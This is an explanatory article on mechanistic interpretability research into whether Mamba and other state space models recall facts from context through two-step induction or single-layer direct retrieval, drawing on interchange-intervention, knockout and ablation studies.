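# Whether state space models implement induction or only direct retrieval

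## Recalling facts from context, induction heads and state space models

State space models (SSMs) are neural networks that process a sequence one element at a time and carry a fixed-size memory, the state, from each element to the next. In language modelling, they are an alternative to the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Both take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token, but they use earlier text differently. A Transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, and its central operation, attention, compares the current token with all of them, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. An SSM updates its state with each token and then discards the token, so the work per token stays the same however long the text gets.

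Mamba is the best-known SSM for language. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) reported that their three-billion-parameter version outperformed Transformers of the same size and matched Transformers twice as large. Scores like these are averaged over a lot of text, so they don't show how a model retrieves a particular fact from earlier in the same text. Researchers have traced this ability in Transformers to a two-step mechanism called induction. They disagree about whether SSMs also use induction or fetch the fact in a single step, which is called direct retrieval.

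### Associative recall

The standard test is associative recall (AR). A string lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model must produce that token's partner. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, give this example:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The answer is 3, because 3 followed C earlier in the string. The first C is the key, 3 is the value, and the C at the end is the query. The experimenter draws new pairs for every string, so a model cannot store in its weights that C goes with 3, since C may go with 7 in the next string.

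Versions of the test differ. Arora and colleagues take keys and values from separate vocabularies and use one query per string. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, let the same token be a key in one string and a value in another. They also use a multi-query version, with several queries after each list and a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, compared with about 50 in the older test. They consider this closer to natural language, which has a large vocabulary and often requires recalling several earlier items at once.

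Ordinary text poses the same problem whenever a phrase recurs. In Gu and Dao's example, once the name "Harry Potter" has appeared, a model should predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again.

### How a two-layer Transformer solves it

Each attention layer contains one or more heads, which work in parallel. At every position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for that position. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of the value vectors. The model adds the result to the residual stream at the current position, which later layers use as input.

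The names are confusing because every token in an AR string has a key vector, a value vector and a query vector, whether the token itself is a key, a value or the query. Here, "key", "value" and "query" alone always refer to tokens, while "key vector", "value vector" and "query vector" refer to the vectors.

A single attention layer fails on the example. The final C can match the earlier C at the third position, but the value vector there carries C. The 3 is at the next position, which holds no record that C came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason two layers are needed, since the value and the query start with no information in common.

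Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers close the gap. Counting layers from zero, the steps are:

1. In layer 0, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies that token across. The position of the 3 now holds two pieces of information: the token here is 3, and the token before it was C.
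2. In layer 1, an induction head builds its key vectors out of the copied information. The query vector of the final C therefore matches the position of the 3. The value vector there carries 3, and the head raises the probability of 3 as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is not a stored table of which token tends to follow which.

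What the induction head needs is a key vector that depends on the preceding token. A separate attention layer is the usual way to get one, but Olsson and colleagues showed that something much simpler will do. They trained Transformers with a "smeared key", in which each head blends the key vector at position j with the one at position j − 1:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number the head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary one-layer Transformers gain little from a longer context. With the smeared key, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, measured as the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Models with two or more layers acquired it earlier in training than they did without the smeared key. The blend is in effect a convolution over two tokens, which is why people still bring up this old result in arguments about Mamba.

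From early on, the term "induction head" has referred to either a two-step circuit or a behaviour. Researchers could read the circuit out of the weights in small attention-only models but not in large models, so there they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the tokens it attends to (copying).

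Even among Transformers, a head can pass that behavioural test without the circuit above. In GPT-2, an early Transformer from OpenAI, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of another mechanism. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position to the current token, and the induction head then attends to the next position after that occurrence. In the AR example, the final C would receive the position number three and attend to position four. Position four, which holds the token 3, never receives a copy of C.

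It is less certain how much of a Transformer's in-context learning depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period that in-context learning improved sharply, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex than the two-head circuit, but holds that the core principle carries over.

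### The state space recurrence

An SSM has no record of individual tokens to search. Take a single channel, meaning one of the many numbers that make up a token's vector. At step t the channel receives a number xₜ and holds a state hₜ, which is a list of N numbers. Two equations govern it:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ

yₜ = cₜ · hₜ

The factor aₜ multiplies each number in the old state and makes it decay. The vector bₜ determines where in the state the new input is written. The output yₜ is read from the state as a weighted sum of its entries, with the vector cₜ as the weights. A layer with D channels has a state of D × N numbers, regardless of the length of the text.

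In older SSMs such as S4, the decay, the write vector and the read vector are the same at every step. This makes training fast, because the whole computation can be done as one long convolution, but it also means that what the layer keeps cannot depend on whether the current token is a C or an F. Gu and Dao instead compute these quantities from the current token, a change they call selection.

In their notation, A is a set of learned constants, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the token, and so does a step size Δₜ. (The capitals have nothing to do with the tokens in the AR example.) The quantities in the recurrence follow from them, entry by entry:

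aₜ = exp(Δₜ A)

bₜ = ((exp(Δₜ A) − 1) / A) Bₜ

cₜ = Cₜ

Because the entries of A are negative in the default set-up, aₜ lies between 0 and 1. A large Δₜ wipes the old state and writes the current token strongly. A Δₜ near zero leaves the state as it was and ignores the token. With only one number per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, the update becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where gₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. At gₜ = 0 nothing changes, and at gₜ = 1 the new input replaces everything. The successor model Mamba-2 follows the same pattern: *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes its state update as one in which an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1 weighs down the past.

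Selection made a large difference on tasks that require ignoring irrelevant tokens. Gu and Dao tested models on copying 16 tokens scattered at random through a string of 4,096. In a network without gates, replacing the S4 layer with a selective one raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%.

### The Mamba block

The recurrence is one part of a Mamba layer. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole block, which we give here in slightly simplified notation. The block starts from the residual stream vector rₜ at position t.

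1. **Input projection.** A learned matrix maps the residual stream to the block's channels: xₜ = W_in rₜ.
2. **Short convolution.** Each channel takes a learned weighted sum over the last few positions, four by default, and passes it through SiLU, a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers: uₜ = SiLU(conv(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₃)).
3. **Selective state update.** The recurrence runs on the convolved input: hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ uₜ. The read-out is sₜ = cₜ · hₜ + d uₜ, where the learned weight d lets the current input bypass the state.
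4. **Gate and output.** A second projection of the residual stream gives gate values, zₜ = SiLU(W_g rₜ). The block multiplies them with the read-out, number by number, and adds the result back: rₜ ← rₜ + W_out (sₜ × zₜ).

This order matters for recall. The model computes aₜ, bₜ and cₜ from uₜ, after the convolution, so the write and read vectors at one position can already reflect the three tokens before it. The block also has two token mixers, or components that move information between positions. According to Wang and colleagues, the convolution handles local dependencies and the state carries information over long distances. The gate is not a token mixer because it acts on each position separately.

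Mamba also has no separate MLP layers, the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention in a Transformer, so the two architectures' layer counts are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues studied a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters alongside a 12-layer Transformer of similar size.

### Write, read and input as key, query and value vectors

The recurrence looks unlike attention, but it is possible to rewrite it in the same form. Substitute the equation for hₜ₋₁ into the one for hₜ, then do the same for hₜ₋₂, and so on back to the start. Apart from the bypass term, the read-out is then a sum over all positions j up to t:

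sₜ = Σⱼ [cₜ · (aₜ aₜ₋₁ … aⱼ₊₁ bⱼ)] uⱼ

The bracket is a single number, the weight that position t gives to position j. Okpekpe and Orvieto arrange these weights in a matrix, just as one would the attention weights of a Transformer. If there is no decay, every a equals 1 and the sum becomes

sₜ = Σⱼ (cₜ · bⱼ) uⱼ

Linear attention is attention without the softmax, the step that normally sharpens the weights and makes them add up to one. In its basic form its output is

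oₜ = Σⱼ (qₜ · kⱼ) vⱼ

where q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors. Term by term, the read vector cₜ plays the part of the query vector, the write vector bⱼ that of the key vector, and the input uⱼ that of the value vector. Decay adds a discount on older positions. Gu and Dao accordingly describe linear attention as a degenerate case of a linear SSM, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Ali and others which found that Mamba implicitly attends to previous tokens through B and C.

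In the AR example, one layer of plain linear attention stores 3 in a direction that depends on the token 3. When the final C arrives, its read vector retrieves what the layer stored in the direction for C, which is C itself. The layer fails because it stored C and 3 separately, which is also why a single layer of ordinary attention fails. Within one layer, Mamba also has a short convolution, which can blend neighbouring tokens before they reach the state, and a decay factor, which at the 3 multiplies what C has just added to the state.

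### Other designs in the comparison

The literature uses "state space model" loosely, and several of the models that researchers compare with Mamba have no state space recurrence in the strict sense. Five of them matter here:

- **H3** places an S4-type SSM between two multiplicative gates, with a short local convolution in front of it.
- **Hyena** keeps the layout of H3 but replaces the SSM with a convolution as long as the text, whose weights come from a small neural network.
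- **BaseConv** mixes tokens by convolution alone; Arora and colleagues ran it with a kernel of three tokens in one layer and a long convolution in the next.
- **Based** alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention.
- **DeltaNet** is a form of linear attention that removes what the state already holds under a key vector before it writes the new value there, so that it can replace one entry without fading the rest.

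### Success on synthetic tests

The idea that SSMs perform induction began with behavioural tests. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), which introduced H3, used two small tasks to find out why earlier SSMs lagged behind attention on language. In the "Induction Head" task, a special marker appears in a string of 30 tokens and returns at the end, where the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. The second task was AR with several pairs. Two-layer H3 models reached 100.0% on the marker task and 99.8% on AR, and attention reached 100.0% on both. Of two earlier SSMs, S4D scored 35.6% on the marker task and 86.0% on AR, and Gated State Spaces scored 6.8% and 78.0%. Guessing would give 5% and 25%.

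Gu and Dao took up the induction task with longer strings. They trained two-layer models on strings of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. Mamba made no errors at any length, up to about 4,000 times the length it had trained on. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | 256 (training length) | 512 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
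| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyena | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Attention (best variant) | 100 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 7.8 | out of memory |

This is an impressive result about length, since guessing would give about 6% and the other models had fallen to roughly that level by 16,384 tokens. But it is weak evidence about mechanism, because all four designs are perfect at the training length despite having very different components for moving information around. The task is also easier than AR in one respect, because a model can do it by remembering a single token and ignoring everything in between, which is how Gu and Dao explain Mamba's success.

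The vocabulary has probably added to the confusion. "Induction head" was originally the name of a component inside a Transformer, but these papers use it as the name of a task, which Gu and Dao even introduce as "a well-known mechanism". A reader could easily conclude that a model that passes the induction heads test must contain induction heads, though neither test involved looking inside the models. Okpekpe and Orvieto later gave a concrete reason to doubt that conclusion: a well-tuned one-layer Mamba can solve multi-query AR, while a one-layer Transformer cannot.

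### The two candidate mechanisms

In the string A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, a model that uses induction first joins C and 3 at some position in the context, before using the query. In the Transformer circuit, that position is the 3, which receives a copy of C. The model then uses the final C to look up the joined pair and retrieve the 3. Arora and colleagues describe this as a two-layer mechanism that stores the association at the value as an intermediate step.

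If a model uses direct retrieval, one layer takes in the string and retrieves the 3 at the query position. No earlier layer has stored C at the position of the 3.

Induction and direct retrieval both give the right answer, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone which one a model uses. They are even harder to distinguish in Mamba, because each layer applies a convolution and then a state update, so recall within a single layer could still involve two steps.

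## How interventions on a model reveal which mechanism it uses

Researchers tell induction from direct retrieval by changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on the answer. The main tool for AR is the interchange intervention, which replaces one activation (an internal vector, such as the residual stream at one position) with its value from a run on a different input. It is also called activation patching or causal tracing.

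### The interchange intervention step by step

Take a trained two-layer model and the string A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C.

1. Run the model on the original string, store its activations, and note the probability it gives to 3. This is the original likelihood.
2. Corrupt the key by replacing the first C with another token, for instance E. The string is now A 2 E 3 F 9 D 1 C. The final C no longer matches anything, so the probability of 3 falls to the corrupted likelihood.
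3. Run the corrupted string again, but overwrite one activation with the one stored in step 1. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Note the new probability of 3, the restored likelihood.

If restoring the activation brings the likelihood close to its original value, the activation held the information about the key that the model needed. If the likelihood stays near the corrupted level, the information either travelled by another route or had not yet reached that point in the model.

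Swapping one token for another has an advantage over adding random noise because it leaves an ordinary sentence, whereas noise can push the model into internal states that no real text would produce. For example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) replaces "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé" in a prompt about which sport the person played.

### Restoring the input of layer 1

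Arora and colleagues intervene on the residual stream between layers 0 and 1 of the two-layer model, one position at a time. The original and corrupted strings differ only in the key token, so if the residual stream at this point differs between the two runs at any other position, layer 0 must have carried information there from the key.

The value token is 3 in both strings, so the stored vector at that position can differ from the corrupted one only by what layer 0 brought over from C. If restoring the stored vector recovers the answer, that position already held both C and 3, and layer 1 used the pair, which is induction.

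The query token is C in both strings, so again only layer 0 can have caused the difference at that position. This time the rest of the context is still corrupted when layer 1 runs, including the position of the 3, which contains no information about C, so layer 1 has no joined pair to find. If the model recovers the answer anyway, layer 0 had already retrieved it, which is direct retrieval.

The key's position works differently because the token there has changed. Restoring it gives layer 1 the original C, but layer 0 has already processed the string with E in its place, so it could not have copied C anywhere. The position of C also can't contain anything about the 3, since the model reads from left to right and the 3 comes later. If the answer returns, layer 1 has connected C with 3 and brought the 3 to the query on its own, which is direct retrieval. When restoration partly succeeds at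 both the key and the query, Arora and colleagues conclude that the two layers share the retrieval.

Restoring the query can't by itself show which layer fetched the answer. In the alternative circuit that Olsson and colleagues found evidence for in GPT-2, layer 0 supplies only the position of the first C and layer 1 fetches the answer, but restoring the query would still bring the answer back. Arora and colleagues also restored the output of each layer's token mixer at the query, to see which layer writes the answer there. Restoring layer 1's output should bring the answer back if layer 0 has only passed on a position, but should do little if layer 0 has already fetched the 3.

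The test also covers only the positions that the experimenter restores. A convolution over four tokens could carry both C and 3 to the F that follows them, and restoring only the key, the value and the query would miss the pair at F.

### The attribution score

Models differ in how well they do before any corruption, so raw probabilities are hard to compare. Arora and colleagues convert them into an attribution score, the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovers:

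attribution score = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Suppose a model gives 3 a probability of 0.90 on the original string, 0.05 after the corruption, and 0.88 after we restore the value position. The score is (0.88 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.98, and we would conclude that nearly all of the recall passes through the value position. If restoring the query position instead gave 0.07, its score would be about 0.02.

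Subtracting the corrupted likelihood keeps correct guesses from raising the score. This matters in Associative Treecall (ATR), a recall test by Arora and colleagues on strings generated by a grammar, because some pairs are more common than others and models often answer correctly even with the key corrupted. Sen Sharma and colleagues use the same formula and call it the "indirect effect".

A model that almost always fails at the task can still get a high score. If the original likelihood is 0.06, the corrupted one 0.03 and the restored one 0.06, the score is a perfect 1. When the original and corrupted likelihoods are nearly equal, tiny fluctuations change the score greatly, so Arora and colleagues discard runs in which the two differ by 0.01 or less.

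### What happens inside a layer

An intervention between layers shows where information has arrived, but not the steps inside the layer that brought it there. This is a small problem in a Transformer, because an ordinary attention layer moves information between positions only once, but a Mamba layer does so twice, first in the convolution and then in the state update. Suppose that the convolution in layer 0 blends C into the position of the 3, the state update stores the 3 under a write vector that depends on C, and the final C, which is the query, reads it out. This two-step lookup brings the answer to the query before layer 1 begins. Restoring the query at that point would recover the answer, so the test would wrongly indicate direct retrieval by layer 0.

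Seeing these steps requires intervening inside the layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues did this by blocking paths in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. They restored the residual stream at one position, then held one component at its corrupted values there in every layer. If the restoration then has less effect, the lost effect must have passed through that component. But they treated the convolution and the state update as a single component, so their experiment cannot show which of the two combined information across tokens.

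In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) intervened deeper inside the layer by swapping the step size Δ, which controls how strongly a token overwrites the state. Their prompts named a person, gave a phone book and then asked for that person's number. The models did much better when a marker word preceded the right entry. Replacing the Δ values for the number's ten digits in the unmarked run with those from the marked run raised accuracy almost to the marked level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. This is good evidence that Δ controls whether the state retains the number, but the experiment did not test whether the model had joined the name to the number before storing it.

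### Mamba's state update as an attention-like matrix

Another approach is to look at which positions a layer reads from, as one would with attention weights. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, arranged the weights of the unrolled recurrence in a matrix. For a string of three tokens it looks like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | c₁ · b₁ | 0 | 0 |
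| Output 2 | c₂ · (a₂b₁) | c₂ · b₂ | 0 |
| Output 3 | c₃ · (a₃a₂b₁) | c₃ · (a₃b₂) | c₃ · b₃ |

The zeros are there because outputs can't depend on later inputs. The other entries can be negative because there is no softmax. Each channel has its own matrix, which is a sum over the N numbers in the channel's state. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has roughly 100 × N times as many of these matrices as a Transformer layer. That is too many to inspect individually, but the matrices follow a common pattern because the channels share their read and write vectors before scaling by Δ. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get one map per layer.

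In the AR example, a large layer 0 entry in the row of the final C and the column of the 3 would suggest that layer 0 reads the answer from there. However, the columns stand for the inputs after the convolution, and each of those can already contain four tokens. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, criticised the original matrix for leaving out the convolution and the gate. They write the whole layer as a product of four matrices:

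H = W α Z M

M applies the convolution, Z applies the SiLU function after it, α is the matrix of Ali and colleagues, and W applies the gate. The columns of H stand for the layer's inputs before the convolution, so they are easier to match to tokens. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) develops another decomposition into token-by-token contributions and tests it on tasks including copying and retrieval.

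Even the fuller matrix does not show whether a layer performs induction. Its entries depend on the input, so the entry may be large because C shaped the write vector at the 3, but it could be just as large if C had no effect. To tell which, we would have to corrupt C and see whether the entry changes.

### Cutting the connection between two tokens

Researchers can use the attention-like matrix to delete a single connection between two positions. In Transformers, attention knockout sets the attention weight between two chosen positions to zero and measures how much the probability of the right answer falls. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted this method to Mamba and Mamba-2 by setting the corresponding entry of the matrix to zero.

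Endy and colleagues used 672 factual prompts that all their models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Such facts come from the model's weights rather than the context, so the task is not AR, but the model still has to move information from the subject's name to the last token. Cutting that connection in the later-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Removing only the slowest-decaying third of the channels had nearly the same effect as removing all of them, while removing the fastest-decaying third did little, as expected if the slow channels carry information over distance.

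Cutting a connection cleanly is harder in Mamba than in a Transformer. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to subtract one token's contribution to a later position, but the model could often still use the token's information because the convolution had spread it over the next three positions and the state passed it on from there. They could not easily subtract these leaks, because the SiLU function after the convolution mixes the contributions nonlinearly. Instead they replaced the token's vector before the convolution with an average, which blocks its route to every later position in that layer. Endy and colleagues respond that their simpler cut reproduces the patterns known from Transformers. That is reasonable support when the cut has an effect. When it has none, a leak remains a possible explanation, especially in AR, where the key and the value are neighbours and leaks of one to three positions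 therefore matter.

Endy and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. It shows that a connection matters but not what passes through it. It also doesn't reveal what the convolution does. They list the convolution among the operations that act on each token independently, but it mixes neighbouring tokens and may combine the key with the value. In their main experiments they cut connections in nine consecutive layers at a time, because cutting fewer had weaker effects, and nine layers are 37.5% of the total in the smallest models. One result is a reason not to read every change literally. In the original Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to almost 1, however low it had been before, and they have no explanation for this.

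### Removing layers and heads

A cruder method is to remove a whole component, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) removed heads from SSMs and from hybrids of SSMs and attention. It treated each SSM head like an attention head and each Mamba layer as a single head, because Mamba doesn't divide its layers into heads.

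Removing a component shows whether a model needs it, but this is weak evidence of which mechanism the model uses. If we delete layer 0 from a two-layer model, recall fails whether the model uses induction, because nothing joins C and 3, or direct retrieval in layer 0, because nothing fetches the 3. Deleting layer 1 is more informative, since a model that finishes its retrieval in layer 0 might still recall correctly. But that model might also fail because its output stage has never received vectors that skipped layer 1.

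Removing part of a model can reduce accuracy by disturbing the model, apart from the loss of what that part computes, and this effect can be large. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied an image classifier that combines Mamba and attention. They compared the usual removal of each block with a disturbance of the same size, whose channels they had shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block computed. Both reduced accuracy by almost the same small amount, which suggests that most of the loss came from disturbing the model at that point rather than from losing the block's computation. In language models, Jiang and Zhang (2026) report in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* that removing two almost entirely different sets of Mamba-2 heads can have similar effects.

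### Training models with fewer layers

Training a smaller model from scratch avoids this kind of damage, because the model learns the task with only the layers it has. If an architecture solves associative recall with a single layer, it does not need an earlier layer to store the key at the value's position. Arora and colleagues trained models with one, two and three layers for this reason, and found that Mamba, unlike attention, does about as well with one layer as with two.

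The experiment shows what an architecture can do, which may differ from what a particular two-layer model has learnt. A two-layer model could still spread the work over both layers even if one is enough, so the result is most convincing when interventions on that model also point to a single layer. Researchers can test the convolution inside a layer in the same way, by training models with a shorter convolution or none, although a model trained without one may learn another solution to the task instead of failing at it.

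## The case that state space models retrieve directly

In the first versions of their paper, from May and June 2025, Arora and colleagues argued that most SSMs recall by direct retrieval. They held that in Mamba or Hyena, a single layer performs all of the recall, and the association first appears at the query. They have since revised their account of Mamba's layer based on additional measurements, but the measurements behind the original claim remain valid.

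### The trained models

Arora and colleagues trained small two-layer models from scratch on AR only. Each layer consists of a token mixer followed by an MLP, except in Mamba, which has no MLPs. The models differ in their token mixers.

Each string contains 32 key-value pairs, a divider token and one query. The key and value vocabularies have 8,192 symbols in total. Training made 16 passes over 100,032 strings, and evaluation used another 320. Only the prediction at the query counted towards the training loss, so training did not reward learning anything else about the strings.

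Arora and colleagues trained models whose width (the length of the residual stream vector) ranged from 16 to 256. For each architecture and width, they tried learning rates (the size of the steps in training) from 0.00003 to 0.03 and reported the most accurate model.

The search over learning rates matters because an experimenter who used a single rate for all models could easily end up looking for the mechanism of recall in a Mamba that had never learnt to recall. In over 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba and Hyena stay near zero accuracy on multi-query AR at most learning rates and jump to almost perfect accuracy at a few, while attention works over a wide range.

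### Where the answer returns

As described above, the intervention corrupts the key, then restores the input of layer 1 at a single position. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for models of width 256. The figures come from a later version of the paper, in which Arora and colleagues report the results as likelihoods and add DeltaNet.

| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
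|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

For attention and Based, restoring the value position recovers all of the original likelihood, and restoring the query has no effect. For Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, the reverse is true. By the attribution score, Mamba recovers 100% of the lost probability at the query and less than 1% at the value. The small numbers elsewhere in the table are close to the 3% or so that a model could achieve by picking one of the string's 32 values at random.

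The Mamba row also shows that layer 1 doesn't need a joined pair from anywhere in the context, including positions that the experimenter didn't restore, such as the F's. When the experimenter restores only the query, layer 1's input at every other position still comes from the corrupted string, yet Mamba's answer returns in full. So if layer 0 forms such a pair, it has finished using it by the time layer 1 begins.

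The pattern largely holds beyond the best model at each width. The first version of the paper gives attribution scores for runs at all learning rates, except those that barely responded to the corruption. Nearly all of the attention runs scored 100% at the value. The best Mamba and Hyena runs scored almost entirely at the query, and weaker runs had a mixture of query and key, meaning that layers 0 and 1 shared the retrieval. The value position played no comparable part in any of the Mamba or Hyena runs.

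Arora and colleagues found further evidence after mistakenly training every architecture with position embeddings, which are vectors that encode each token's position. The software they used is meant to apply these only to attention. When they compared the two set-ups, SSMs generally did worse with the embeddings, while the accuracy of attention of width 256 fell from 100.00% to 5.62% without them. This fits the two-step account of attention, since a head that copies each token to the next position needs position information to identify that position. SSMs process tokens in order, so they don't need embeddings to supply this information.

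### The narrow Mamba and the models that failed

Mamba's results are mostly the same at smaller widths. At widths of 64 and 128, it gives the right answer a likelihood of 79.4% and 88.7%, respectively, and all of this likelihood returns at the query. At width 16, the likelihood is only 6.5% because the model has barely learnt the task.

The result is different at width 32, where the original likelihood is 74.4% and the corrupted one is 3.2%. Restoring the query gives only 3.4%, while restoring the key gives 70.9%. In this model, layer 0 has fetched nothing, and layer 1 both connects the first C with the 3 and takes the 3 to the query. Arora and colleagues also count this as direct retrieval, just one layer later. That seems right by their definition, because restoring the value gives 3.1%, no better than leaving the string corrupted. Although the model has two layers, it doesn't use the first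 to prepare the pair for the second.

H3 and BaseConv did not learn the task. H3 gives the right answer a likelihood of at most 1.8% at any width. BaseConv reaches 8.5% at width 256, but it still reaches 7.8% when the key is corrupted, so it makes almost no use of the key. Inferring a mechanism from such models would be unwise. The first version of the paper describes the best H3 runs as retrieving directly in layer 0, but the later version only lists H3 as a failure. This failure also doesn't establish that H3 is incapable of recall in general, since it was almost perfect on the much easier AR test in the paper that introduced it.

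The claim about SSMs therefore rests mainly on Mamba and DeltaNet. Hyena has the same pattern but usually gets the answer wrong. Based, which the literature also counts as an SSM, works like attention instead. Its short convolution carries the key to the value, and its linear attention looks the pair up. The mechanism in this experiment differs between individual designs, so "SSMs retrieve directly" is only a rough summary.

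### Models with one layer and with three

If layer 0 does all the work in a two-layer Mamba, a Mamba with only one layer ought to do just as well. Arora and colleagues trained one-layer versions of their models on the same task. At width 256 the one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer model. Hyena scored 31.56% with one layer and 29.69% with two. Attention and Based, which need the position of the value as an intermediate stop, failed with one layer. (A one-layer Based model is only its convolution layer, so it could hardly have succeeded.)

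Of 320 evaluation strings, Mamba answered 308 correctly with one layer and 292 with two, while Hyena answered 101 and 95. Differences of this size could come from how well a particular run went, so they don't show that Mamba does better with one layer. The argument relies on the finding that removing a layer doesn't reduce Mamba's accuracy but leaves attention unable to do the task.

The one-layer models also rule out a possibility that restoring the query leaves open, which is that layer 0 passes on only the position of the first C and layer 1 fetches the 3. A one-layer Mamba has no later layer to fetch the 3.

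Okpekpe and Orvieto independently found the same contrast on multi-query AR, using their own tuning. One-layer attention reached 2% accuracy and one-layer Mamba reached 99%. Widening the attention model, up to 2,048, did not help, and it recalled about one pair per string on average. In a test with 16 pairs in 256 tokens, a one-layer Mamba of width 64 was enough. One-layer Hyena also solved this test but needed a width of 1,024, which suggests that its poor score in the table is due more to its size than to the lack of a second layer.

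Okpekpe and Orvieto also looked at how the loss falls during training, since in Transformers a sudden drop accompanies the formation of induction heads. I would not put much weight on this evidence, because a sudden drop evidently doesn't require a working induction circuit. The one-layer attention model has one even though it never learns to recall. Hyena's smooth improvement looks like evidence for direct retrieval, but the one-layer Mamba has a sudden drop too.

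A third layer gives a model another place to do the recall. Arora and colleagues restored each token mixer's output at the query and found that Mamba and Hyena do the recall mainly in layer 0, regardless of the number of layers. Some Mamba runs also do it in the last layer, but no three-layer Mamba run does it in the middle one. Attention and Based mainly use layer 1, the earliest layer where the second step of induction can happen, though layer 2 also contributes in some three-layer runs. Adding the third layer hardly changes accuracy, except for a large drop for Mamba at width 32 that may be a failure of training.

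Extra layers can add memory to a model that retrieves directly. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) shows this theoretically for a simplified version of Mamba. It constructs weights with which a single layer solves multi-query AR, then stacks such layers. The residual stream passes on the original sequence along with whatever the earlier layers have recalled, so each layer can attempt the same task. A model with L layers and a state of size N then succeeds with the same probability as a single layer with a state of size L × N. In this construction, no layer prepares anything for the next. The result proves only that such weights exist, and the small trained models don't seem to use their layers this way much, since recall often happens in layer 0 alone.

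### Why one layer of attention has trouble

The failure of one-layer attention has a theoretical explanation. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer Transformer needs to grow in proportion to the length of the string. Their proof uses strings of this form:

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₖ fₖ ?

The values f are zeros and ones. The keys e are all 0 except one, which is "?", and the model must output the value that follows the "?". The string has n = 2k + 1 tokens.

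Now suppose that two people share the string. Alice knows all the values, and Bob knows which key is the "?". At the last position, an attention head computes a weighted average over all positions, and each term in it depends on a single token and its position:

output = (sum over the values + sum over the keys + the query's own term) / (total weight)

Alice can therefore work out the part that comes from the values without knowing anything about the keys. For a head of width m, this part boils down to m numbers and a total weight. She sends them to Bob, who adds his own terms and reads off the answer. But Alice doesn't know which value Bob will need, so if the method works for every possible "?", her message must contain all k of them. With h heads and p bits for each number, the message has a length of at most C × h × m × p bits, where C is a constant. It follows that

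h × m × p ≥ k / C = (n − 1) / 2C

Two layers can do the task with far fewer resources. The number of heads and the width can stay fixed, and the precision grows only with the logarithm of n.

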